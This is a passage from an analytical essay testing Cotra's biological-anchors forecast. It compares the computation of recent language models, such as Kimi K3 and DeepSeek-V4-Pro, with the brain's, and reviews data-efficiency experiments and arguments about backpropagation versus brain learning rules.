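GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and, when running, uses two FLOP per parameter for each token. At three tokens per subjective second, it uses about 1e12 FLOP per subjective second, a thousandth of Cotra's central figure for the brain. Training used three times as much compute per token.

### Running a current model

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a model that the Chinese company released in July 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a design that divides most of a network into small parts and runs only a few of them on each token. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token:

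FLOP per token = 2 × 1.04e11 = 2.1e11

Developers of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes, but K3 is a reasonable stand-in. On most of Moonshot's tests, it scored close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came even closer to the leading models. The programmer Simon Willison reported that it scored 55 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

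K3 generates text about 11 times as fast as people read. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives K3's output speed as 32.9 tokens per second.

| Speed | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Compared with 1e15 (brain) | Compared with 1e16 (Cotra's median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reading speed | 3 | 6e11 | 1/1,600 | 1/16,000 |
| K3's output speed | 32.9 | 7e12 | 1/150 | 1/1,500 |

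The a reading-speed figure is the right comparison for the runtime multiplier because it measures FLOP per subjective second. If K3 were a transformative model, the multiplier would be 0.0006, below the 0.01 at the bottom of Cotra's range. Using the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 FLOP/s, would raise K3's ratio to 0.06, still well below Cotra's median of 10. A closed model with ten times K3's active parameters would have a ratio of 0.006 on the central brain figure.

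K3 also uses only about 60% as much computation per subjective second as GPT-3, despite being far more capable. Most of the improvement since 2020 came from more training, more stored parameters, better methods and longer reasoning during use.

Counting two FLOP per active parameter leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes little computation for short texts but can account for most of the total for very long ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, its V4-Pro model uses 27% as many FLOP per token as the older V3.2 when working with a million tokens of text. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and V3.2 has 37 billion, so at that length V3.2 must use at least 4.9 times as much computation as the two-FLOP rule implies. A similar correction would raise K3's ratio to about 0.003.

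K3 also uses far less computation per parameter than Cotra expected, about 0.2 FLOP per subjective second instead of about 30. At reading speed, each parameter is active about once every nine seconds, close to the low end of Carlsmith's range of firing rates for synapses. K3 is therefore much closer to a brain in storage than in computation, though a brain still has 36 to 360 times as many synapses as K3 has parameters.

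### Hidden reasoning and parallel agents

A subjective second is a poor unit for comparing a brain with a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, as K3 always does. The model might generate thousands of tokens on a problem that a person solves in a minute, so computation per completed task is a fairer measure.

K3 would have to process about 4,800 tokens for every second of a person's work to use as much computation as the brain, or 140 million tokens for an eight-hour task. One copy running for eight hours generates just under a million. It also has to read files and the results of its own actions, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. If it read ten tokens for each one it wrote, it would use about 2e18 FLOP in total, or 8% of what a brain performs in eight hours.

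The cost of testing K3 gives a rough check that includes its hidden reasoning. Running it through the whole Artificial Analysis index cost $2,437, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. K3's price was $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, so the money bought between 160 million and 810 million tokens, depending on the mix. That is 3e19 to 2e20 FLOP, which a brain performs in 9 to 47 hours. (Discounts for text that the model had already processed would allow more tokens, but those need little new computation.)

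Large teams of agents, which are copies of a model working on parts of a problem, can multiply these figures by thousands. Suppose 10,000 copies of K3 worked on one mathematical problem for 100 hours, each generating text at its usual speed. Together they would use about 2.5e22 FLOP, which a mathematician's brain performs in about 7,000 hours, or three and a half working years. For a model ten times as large, the equivalent would be 35 working years.

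These figures compare a model with a whole brain, which also sees, hears and controls a body. But even if only a tenth of the brain's computation goes into an eight-hour programming task, K3's 2e18 FLOP would be slightly less than that tenth. This suggests an efficiency factor of around 1 on tasks that models can complete, compared with Cotra's 100. The result is biased in favour of machines, since it leaves out every task they fail.

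### The computation used in training

In training, a model uses about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. That took 6 × 4.9e10 × 3.3e13 = 9.7e24 FLOP, about ten times the computation of a human upbringing and a hundredth of the lifetime anchor's median. DeepSeek-V3, from 2024, took about 3e24 FLOP. Moonshot's earlier model took about the same, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with one of the smallest totals among large recent models. Its 13 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens imply 1.3e24 FLOP, slightly more than the computation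 of one upbringing.

The biggest American developers use far more training computation, and outsiders have to estimate how much. Epoch AI works from reports of chips and training time where it can, and otherwise infers the computation from a model's test scores. In checks on models with known totals, estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of used about 5e26 FLOP and produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Larger runs have probably followed. One informal estimate for the biggest models of 2026 is 1.3e27 FLOP, and extending Epoch AI's growth trend from Grok 4 would give about twice that.

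| Model | Experience in lifetimes | Training FLOP | Multiple of one upbringing (1e24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 100 | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 5,700 | 1.3e24 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 5,200 | 3e24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11,000 | 9.7e24 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | – | 2.1e25 | 21 |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 6.4e25 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 1.5e26 | 150 |
| Grok 3 | – | 4.6e26 | 460 |
| Grok 4 | – | 5e26 | 500 |

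(Experience assumes three tokens a second. Epoch AI calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative.)

V4-Pro had 110 times as much experience as GPT-3, but its training took only ten times the computation a brain does during an upbringing, because the model is so much smaller than a brain. Figures calculated from token counts are somewhat low because they leave out later stages of training. For example, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to reproduce their skills.

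Cotra's data rule suggests that language models learn from very frequent feedback. With 1.6 trillion total parameters, V4-Pro should need about 1e13 data points. It trained on 1.1e13 subjective seconds of text, so each data point lasted about one second. Counting only the active parameters gives 18 seconds. Both figures are in the lower half of her short-horizon range. But the rule fits language models only loosely, because the same calculation for GPT-3 gives 0.06 seconds, less time than it takes to read one token.

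### Adjusting for newer algorithms

Cotra's median of 1e27 FLOP for the lifetime anchor is an estimate of what 2020 algorithms would need. Grok 4 was trained with 5e26 FLOP, but its developers had five more years of better algorithms. Cotra assumed that, for this anchor, such improvements would halve the computation needed every 3.5 years. At that rate, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.3e27 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is above her original median but below the 1e28 she reached after ruling out small training runs.

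Progress may have been faster than she assumed. Moonshot estimates that K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of a given amount of computation as that of Kimi K2, which is a year older. At that rate, five years of progress would make computation about 100 times as effective, and Grok 4's training would be equivalent to 5e28 FLOP with 2020 methods. But a comparison between two models from one company doesn't establish a trend for the whole field.

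Adjusting the runtime figure is harder. K3's ratio of 0.0006 reflects 2026 algorithms, while Cotra's multiplier of 10 is for 2020 algorithms. A 2020 design would have needed to be larger to match K3, if it could have matched it at all. Nobody has measured how much larger, and part of the improvement comes from training models to reason at length, which developers had barely begun to do in 2020. Raising K3's ratio to Cotra's median would require an adjustment of more than 10,000-fold.

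### Cannell's argument from total training computation

In 2022, Cannell proposed a much simpler rule than Cotra's. He argued that the ability of a good learning system, whether a brain or a network, depends mainly on the total computation it performs while learning:

P = C × T

Here C is the computation per step and T is the number of steps. The rule assumes that the system stores roughly as much information as it learns from, so neither storage nor data limits it. Cannell supported the rule with a list of brains and networks in order of P, a selection of which is shown below.

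| System | Computation while learning |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 1e11 |
| Honeybee | 1e17 |
| AlexNet (image classifier, 2012) | 5e17 |
| Lizard | 1e19 |
| Cat | 2e21 |
| Raven | 2e22 |
| GPT-3 | 3e23 |
| Language areas of the human brain | 1e24 |
| Human | 1e25 |

Cannell thinks most people would rank these systems by ability in about the same order. He also cites brain-imaging studies in which language models predicted activity in the brain's language areas well, which suggests that both learn similar things. He concludes that human intelligence comes from a scaled-up primate brain and a long childhood, not from a special design. He extends the trend in training computation to predict that AI will become about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, with a 75% chance by 2032.

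He estimated that a human upbringing takes 1e25 FLOP, ten times Cotra's figure, so matching it would mean a lifetime multiplier of 10 in her terms. He thought her method failed on past cases, because its long horizons and large data requirements implied that machines should still have been far from primate-level vision.

Readers of his essay objected to some of the rankings. One thought that DeepMind's Gato, a network trained on hundreds of different tasks, was less capable than a typical lizard, and that Google's PaLM was far below human level despite using 2.6e24 FLOP. Cannell answered that PaLM should be compared with the brain's language areas alone. He added that enough computation makes general intelligence possible, but that most large training runs would still fail to produce it, because general intelligence also requires a suitable design and suitable things to learn from.

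That answer makes the rule hard to test. In 2023, GPT-4 used twice Cannell's figure for a human, and Grok 4 later used 50 times that figure, yet neither could do everything a person can. More computation also doesn't reliably make one model better than another. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. V4-Pro used less than half of GPT-4's training computation, but DeepSeek reports that it outperforms GPT-5.2, a much later model than GPT-4, on standard reasoning tests.

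Cannell could reply that his list covers 14 orders of magnitude, so exceptions of one or two orders of magnitude hardly affect it. But a pattern that loose is too coarse to settle the size of the multiplier. If networks needed 100 times as much computation as brains to learn equally well, GPT-3 would rank beside a cat instead of above a raven, and nobody has a test to determine which ranking is right. Byrnes raises the deeper problem that, if the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a neural network's, there is no reason to expect ability to grow with computation in the same way in both.

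### What the models of late 2026 can do

Leading models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also helped settle several of the best-known open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. In Moonshot's tests, K3 correctly answered 93.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions and completed about 85% of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer.

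The same tests also show large gaps. K3 passed only 42% of the very long programming tasks, 33% of the simulated customer-service cases at a bank and 31% of the office automation tasks. None of the five other models Moonshot listed did better on any of these tests, though newer models have since beaten some of the scores. On research-level physics problems, K3 scored 23%, and the best model scored 32%.

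Language models also learn differently from a new employee, who gets better at a job over months. Their parameters normally stay fixed after training, and they carry lessons forward mainly by rereading notes or earlier text. *DeepSeek-V4* lists online learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it, as future work. This matters for Cotra's forecast because she thought a transformative model might need to learn quickly from little experience, and that training this ability might require very long horizons.

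### Two ways to read the evidence

One interpretation is that Cotra's multipliers were too high. Models already do work that people need years of education to do, using less than a hundredth of the brain's computation per subjective second. Cotra thought a small model with quick feedback could make the lifetime anchor true, but she considered this unlikely. V4-Pro, at about 3e11 FLOP per subjective second, closely matches such a model. She also argued that if the lifetime anchor were right, investors should already have been paying far more for AI companies and the chips they use, and they have since begun to.

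If models like these turn out to be transformative after modest improvements, the runtime multiplier would be too high by a factor of at least 1,000, but the lifetime multiplier would be about right. Grok 4 used 500 times the computation of an upbringing, and the largest runs of 2026 probably used more than 1,000 times as much. The neural network anchors would be far too high. Even the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP is 20,000 times what Grok 4 used, and algorithmic progress would probably explain only part of that gap.

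The other interpretation is that these models are still not what Cotra meant. She defined a transformative model by its effect on the economy, and at the end of 2026 no large economy was growing at close to 30% a year. She also expected models with short horizons to do a lot of useful work, such as customer service, routine coding and research assistance, without being transformative. Proofs of famous conjectures go well beyond her examples, but proofs are unusually easy to check, which makes it easier to train a model to write them than to train one to run a company. Some of the delay in economic growth could also come from businesses, which take years to reorganise around a new technology.

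On this second reading, current models provide only lower limits. The lifetime multiplier must be above 500 for the algorithms of 2025, which rules out much of the lower half of Cotra's distribution for the lifetime anchor. The lower limit on the runtime multiplier is far weaker. A model that uses her median of 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have about 1.7 quadrillion active parameters, 16,000 times as many as K3. Nobody has trained a model close to that size, so the shortcomings of current models can't show whether a transformative model needs ten times the brain's computation or a hundredth of it.

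## Controlled experiments on how much data learners need

Cotra's main reason for a large lifetime multiplier is that machines need far more experience than people. Much of her evidence comes from systems such as GPT-3, which was trained on 100 lifetimes' worth of reading, whose developers had plenty of data and little reason to use less. Other researchers have given machines roughly as much experience as a young child or animal gets and measured what the machines learn from it.

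### Language from a child's share of words

Children learn language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. In the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on a child-sized amount of text. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million. The organisers supply children's stories, transcribed conversations, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants can use other text.

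The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as whether the verb agrees with its subject. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from several years of this research. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual adults score about 89%.

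Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children handle syntax like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words. In *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a similar test for Romanian, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text. If GPT-BERT kept gaining five points for each tenfold increase in text, it would match individual adults at about 300 million words. That is six times what a five-year-old has heard, a much smaller gap than a factor of 1,000.

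The estimate favors the models. A child hears each sentence once, while most of these models go over their text 3 to 10 times. Counting ten passes as ten times the experience would raise the gap to a factor of about 60. A much larger language model, trained on far more than 100 million words, also wrote a third of GPT-BERT's text.

Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. On PoSH-Bench, a test of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65%. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. For these constructions, extrapolation gives no finite estimate of how much more data models need than people do.

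The latest results are similarly uneven. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, used an autonomous AI research system to build the model that led the Strict-Small track on 8 September 2026. The ten models they list scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP and 36% to 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%. The BLiMP scores are lower than GPT-BERT's 81% from two years earlier, probably in part because the organisers now limit training to the equivalent of ten passes through the data. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, say they introduced the limit after seeing that extra passes improved scores and so favoured teams with more computing power.

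More text does not always help on these tests. Charpentier and colleagues report that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions. But the small models could not learn a new task from a few examples in their input. The organisers cite evidence that the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Learning from a few examples matters more to Cotra's forecast than grammar does.

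### Words and objects from a child's head camera

A child also sees what people are talking about. Researchers study this with SAYCam, a set of recordings from cameras that three young children wore for about two hours a week. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports a total of 194 hours of recordings from one child, known as S, between the ages of 6 and 30 months.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network called CVCL on 61 hours of S's video, about 1% of the child's waking life over that period, paired with transcripts of what adults were saying. The network learned to give a video frame and the words spoken at that moment similar internal representations. When tested on matching a word such as "ball" to one of four pictures from S's recordings, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on 400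 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored 67%. CVCL had only 37,500 utterances to learn from, but it had the advantage of training on video from the same home as the test pictures.

The experiment shows that a network with no special mechanism for learning words can learn some from a small sample of a toddler's life. It cannot show whether the network or the child learned more from the same experience, because nobody gave the child the same test. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to all three children with seven times as much data. Critics had also objected that networks see their data repeatedly and in shuffled order, but the model in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) learned words from a single pass through the video in its original order.

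A child has to work out alone which remarks refer to something in view, but some of the training data has been filtered to remove many that don't. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) used a separate trained network to discard clips in which the speech did not match the picture, and kept 138 of 478 hours after this and other filters.

*Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) tested how well networks trained on the recordings' video alone, without words, could support object recognition. The network trained on video from one child, S, scored 69.7 on a scale where a network trained on all of ImageNet scores 100. Training on a tenth of ImageNet gave the same score, and an untrained network scored 18.6. Adding the other two children's video more than doubled the data but raised the score only to 70.2.

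### Chicks and networks with the same view

Researchers can control everything a chick sees, which they cannot do with a child. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment in which chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with screens for two of its walls. For the first week, each chick saw one virtual object turning through a 60-degree range. Chicks form an attachment to the first thing they see, so in the second week the experimenters showed the familiar object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks succeeded at all 11 new viewpoint ranges.

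Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around it to collect 80,000 images for each version of the experiment. They used these images to train vision transformers, networks that start with almost no assumptions about how images are structured. The networks learned to represent images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other as similar. All but the smallest network clearly matched or beat the chicks at telling the two objects apart from new angles.

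The machines therefore did at least as well as the chicks, but the tests differed. After training the networks, the team fitted a simple classifier to each network's output using 11,000 labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks had no labels and had never seen the second object. When the team replaced the classifier with a method that used no labels, the network still beat chance, which is a weaker result than matching the chicks. The chicks' scores may also understate their ability, since a chick can recognise an object and still walk away from it.

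The amount of data is also hard to compare. The networks trained on 80,000 images, which is a little over two hours of viewing at ten images a second. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn's visual system learns from about 430,000 images a day, or 3 million in a week, nearly 40 times as many. The networks needed less variety than the chick but more repetition. They went over their images 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, more than twice the chick's 3 million.

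### Inborn structure

One standard explanation for why humans need less data than machines is that evolution has already done some of the learning. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that rule most of them out. Cotra's fourth reason for a large lifetime multiplier is a general version of this idea.

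The vision experiments give it modest support. Pandey and colleagues also trained convolutional networks, which have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. These beat the transformers by 7.3%, so built-in structure helped, but the transformers matched the chicks without it. In *Objects Before Words* (2026), Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues gave a network for head-camera video a built-in tendency to pick out objects, and it scored 2.6 percentage points higher than CVCL. Both gains are far too small to explain a 100-fold or 1,000-fold data gap.

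Inborn structure is more plausible for grammar, where models fail on the constructions that Chomsky's argument concerns. Most BabyLM entries also generalise from surface features such as word order, whereas people use sentence structure. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models have not refuted Chomsky, but that the failure of current models does not prove him right either. Wilcox et al. (2025) are more positive, arguing that the BabyLM challenge showed models can learn robust generalisations from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in the way people do.

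In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2024) argues against the idea that brains have a far superior architecture. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that neurons could plausibly use, but none has clearly beaten the standard method for training artificial networks. The human brain also looks like a scaled-up primate brain, as Cannell argued. This is a good argument against a special human learning rule but a weaker one against inborn knowledge, which people could share with other primates.

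### Richer sensory input

The other standard explanation is that children get much more data than a word count measures, because they also see, hear and touch things. Cannell, for example, compares GPT-3's training text with everything a person sees, measuring both in bits.

Gwern considers such comparisons meaningless because most of the input is redundant. Someone looking at a screen receives an enormous number of bits and learns almost nothing from most of them. Networks, including fairly small ones, can learn to represent a picture with a few hundred to a thousand tokens. Gwern also points out that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

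Allowing for redundancy greatly reduces the sensory total but does not make it negligible. Suppose a picture is worth 300 tokens and a child sees something new every ten seconds. By the age of five, the child has seen 2.4 billion tokens, about 35 times as many as it has heard in language. GPT-3's data would then be about 120 times the child's, compared with 4,500 times if only language is counted. The ten-second interval is a guess, and an interval of one minute would make the ratio about 600.

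The experiments gave mixed results on whether more data helps. In the head-camera study, video from two more children added almost nothing, as Gwern would expect. But the chick networks kept improving as the number of images rose from 1,250 to 80,000, even though every image showed the same object in the same chamber, so near-duplicates evidently have some value for learning to see.

BabyLM offers little evidence that seeing helps with language. No entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and neither did the only such entry in 2025. The best of the organisers' image-and-text models averaged 55.8 on the language tests, compared with 63.0 for their best text-only model. However, these experiments poorly imitate childhood, because the models received captioned photographs through a fixed, separately trained network, and only half their words came from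 ordinary text.

Children also choose what to look at and ask about, while all these networks learned passively. Choosing good examples can in principle save a great deal of data, but Gwern doubts that this choice explains much, because children explore new games more or less at random and will happily watch the same video hundreds of times.

### Buying data efficiency with computation

A data gap of 100 is a compute gap of 100 only if both learners use the same computation per second of experience. The BabyLM models use far less than a child. The organisers' GPT-BERT model for the 2025 Strict track has about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens in ten passes:

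6 × 1.2e8 × 1.6e9 = 1.2e18 FLOP

A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s for five years performs 1.6e23 FLOP, more than 100,000 times as much as the model used. Even if only 1% of that went into learning language, the model used less than a thousandth of the child's computation. The model also learned less than the child, so this comparison doesn't measure efficiency, but developers could spend far more computation trying to get more out of the same text and still use less than the child.

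The simplest way to do that is to repeat the text. Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a token in a second pass is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of the repeated tokens falls to half that of new ones after about four to ten passes, depending on how much training each parameter gets. With a fixed amount of text, further computation eventually makes the model worse because the model starts to memorise the text.

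Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, express the limit as a formula. However many times a model with N parameters repeats D tokens, the text is never worth more than

effective data = D × (1 + R), where R = e^10.93 × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

By Qin and colleagues' formula, repeating a text at 20 tokens per parameter can make it as useful as at most 5 times as much new text for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest they trained. Extrapolating to 70 billion parameters lowers that limit to 1.6 times. Chai and Xiong dispute part of the formula. In their runs, repeated text was worth more when there were more tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues found it was worth less. Both teams agree that further repetition eventually stops helping.

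Larger models and groups of models can learn more from the same amount of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens, slightly more than BabyLM's larger limit, with unlimited computation. With standard settings, models beyond a certain size got worse. The researchers fixed this with up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Together, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to infinitely many, infinitely large models raised this only to 5.17 times.

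Saving data this way took much more computation. If each of the five models made 16 passes, as the team's rule of thumb implies, training the group took about 1.3e20 FLOP. The best standard model, with 600 million parameters, would have taken about 6e18 FLOP for eight passes. The group therefore used roughly 20 times as much computation to cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Training the standard model on 3.75 times as much text would have taken only 3.75 times the computation, so a developer who can get more text has no reason to use less.

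Saving data can take much less extra computation when the model already knows a lot. Kim and colleagues gave a general-purpose Llama model further training in mathematics. A group of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained by the usual method on 73 billion. Eight copies process 32 billion tokens per pass, so with two to four passes the group would use 17.5 times less data for about the same total computation. Part of the gain came from better training settings. The experiment is closer to an adult taking up a new subject than to a child learning to speak.

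Developers can also use computation to write new training text. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 4.1 percentage points higher with synthetic text than with repetition of the original. Qin and colleagues found that simple paraphrasing beat repetition only for small models. Their paraphrases also came from a model trained on far more text than the one being tested, so they brought in outside data. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by training a new model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an earlier model of the same size. The new model outperformed the earlier one, although neither was trained on any other data.

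GPT-3's 100 lifetimes of reading therefore reflect how cheap text is more than how much a network needs. This weakens Cotra's argument from data, but it does not lower the lifetime multiplier by the same factor, because most of these methods, like the game-playing systems that learned from two hours of play, use more computation to make up for having less data.

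## Theoretical arguments about which learner should be more efficient

The experiments with children, chicks and small language models show how large some of the gaps in data are, but not why they exist. A comment under *Predictive coding has been unified with backpropagation* lists five explanations that people have seriously defended: human brains are bigger, childhood prepares them for later tasks, evolution supplied instincts, the brain has a special architecture, or it has a better learning rule. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, suspects that machines have the better learning rule.

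### Credit assignment and backpropagation

When a network misclassifies a cat as a dog, perhaps billions of parameters, also called weights, could have contributed to the mistake. To correct it, the training program must solve the credit assignment problem, which is working out which weights to change and in which direction.

Machine learning solves it with backpropagation, which Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986. The program runs the network forwards on an example and measures the error as a single number, the loss L. It then calculates the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. In a four-layer network whose layers have activities x1 to x4, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient for the first set of weights, w1:

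∂L/∂w1 = ∂L/∂x4 × ∂x4/∂x3 × ∂x3/∂x2 × ∂x2/∂w1

The program calculates this product starting from the output end. It works out once how each layer's activity affects the loss, then reuses the result for all the weights in earlier layers. The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights the network has. The program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

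### Learning by random changes

A simpler learner could change its weights at random and keep the changes that help. The mathematics shows why this works badly in large networks. Suppose a network has N weights and a true gradient g, with components g1 to gN. The learner adds σεi to each weight, where σ is a tiny step size and each εi is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss changes by about

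ΔL ≈ σ × (g1ε1 + g2ε2 + … + gNεN)

The learner knows ΔL and its own random changes, so it can estimate each component of the gradient as

estimate of gi = (ΔL / σ) × εi = gi εi² + εi × (sum of gj εj over all the other weights)

The first term averages gi, the correct value. The second averages zero but adds noise from every other weight in each trial. The variance of the estimate, summed over all the weights, is (N + 1) × |g|², where |g|² is the squared length of the true gradient. The noise in one trial is therefore about N times as strong as the signal, so the learner must average about N trials to make them equal.

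For GPT-3, that means about 1.75e11 forward passes to roughly estimate a gradient that backpropagation calculates exactly using the compute of three forward passes. This is close to a worst case. A learner can sometimes make progress with far fewer trials, because noise in directions that barely affect the loss does little harm.

The same calculation suggests that brains do not learn this way either. With 1e14 synapses and one trial a second, a billion-second upbringing provides only a hundred-thousandth of the trials needed for one good estimate. Varying the activity of whole neurons instead of single synapses reduces N to 1e11, which is still 100 times the number of trials available. The brain must therefore send its neurons more specific information about their errors than a single score, unless most synapses hardly matter to most tasks.

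### Why a brain may be unable to run backpropagation

Quanta Magazine (2021) reports that backpropagation does not fit the brain's anatomy and physiology, particularly in the cortex. The backward pass uses the same connection strengths as the forward pass, but synapses mostly carry signals one way, so a brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) lists several other difficulties. Backpropagation predicts and learns in separate phases, and the network must store its activity from the first phase for use in the second. It also assumes that learning signals don't change the network's activity, whereas in living brains they affect it strongly.

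Neuroscientists have therefore looked for rules that do a similar job to backpropagation using local signals. In feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random connections, and the forward connections gradually adapt to make those errors useful. Equilibrium propagation nudges the output towards the right answer and compares the network's activity before and after the nudge. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of another, and the network changes to reduce the prediction errors. The 2026 paper proposes a cortical circuit with dedicated error neurons that learns continuously, without separate phases. This shows that a brain could approximate backpropagation, but not that it does.

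*Brains and backprop* argues that finding out whether the brain uses backpropagation could settle much of the disagreement about how far AI is from human intelligence. If it does, machine learning already has one of the brain's main ingredients, and the data gap must come from something else. If the brain uses another learning rule, forecasters would still need to know whether that rule is better.

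### Hinton's argument from the number of connections

In an interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton says the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain, yet knew far more than any person. He infers that they have a better way of getting knowledge into connections. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports Hinton's estimate that models know a thousand times as much as a person. Together, these estimates imply that each connection in a model holds 100,000 times as much knowledge as a synapse.

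This comparison leaves out how much each learner had to learn from. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, whereas a brain has about 100,000 synapses for every second of an upbringing. A person may know fewer facts than the model because people read much less. A learning rule that is good at storing a huge amount of text in a small network is not necessarily good at learning from a few examples in a network with connections to spare.

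It is also unclear how much a brain stores. Cannell multiplies 2e14 synapses by five bits each to get 1e15 bits, far more than a trillion 16-bit weights can hold. Byrnes argues for less than 1e11 bits of incompressible learned information, or about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Hinton's inference is plausible if Byrnes's figure is right, but weak if Cannell's is.

Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, also argues that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware, which computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages. This argument does not depend on counting how much each learner knows. The noise calculation shows why some alternatives scale badly. But Hinton compares backpropagation only with procedures that researchers have invented, and the brain's may not be among them.

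Hinton thinks backpropagation makes machines efficient in some ways, but not in their use of energy. In a panel discussion at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), he suggested that digital intelligence may be a better form of intelligence, but one that could not have evolved because it takes so much energy. Analytics India Magazine quotes him making a similar point in a 2024 lecture. On this view, the brain's low power consumption is not evidence that it learns well.

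### A brain-like rule that learns faster

The best evidence against Hinton's suggestion comes from *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024). They propose that the brain uses "prospective configuration", in which neurons first settle into the activity that would have produced the right answer, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time. Backpropagation changes the weights first.

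In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the connections that led it to expect the sound. Some of those connections also support the expectation of smelling salmon, so the bear becomes less confident in that expectation too, even though it was correct.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the difference. One weight connects the input to the hidden unit, and two more connect the hidden unit to the outputs, "water" and "salmon". If the input is 1 and all three weights start at 1, both outputs are initially 1, but the correct answers are 0 for water and 1 for salmon.

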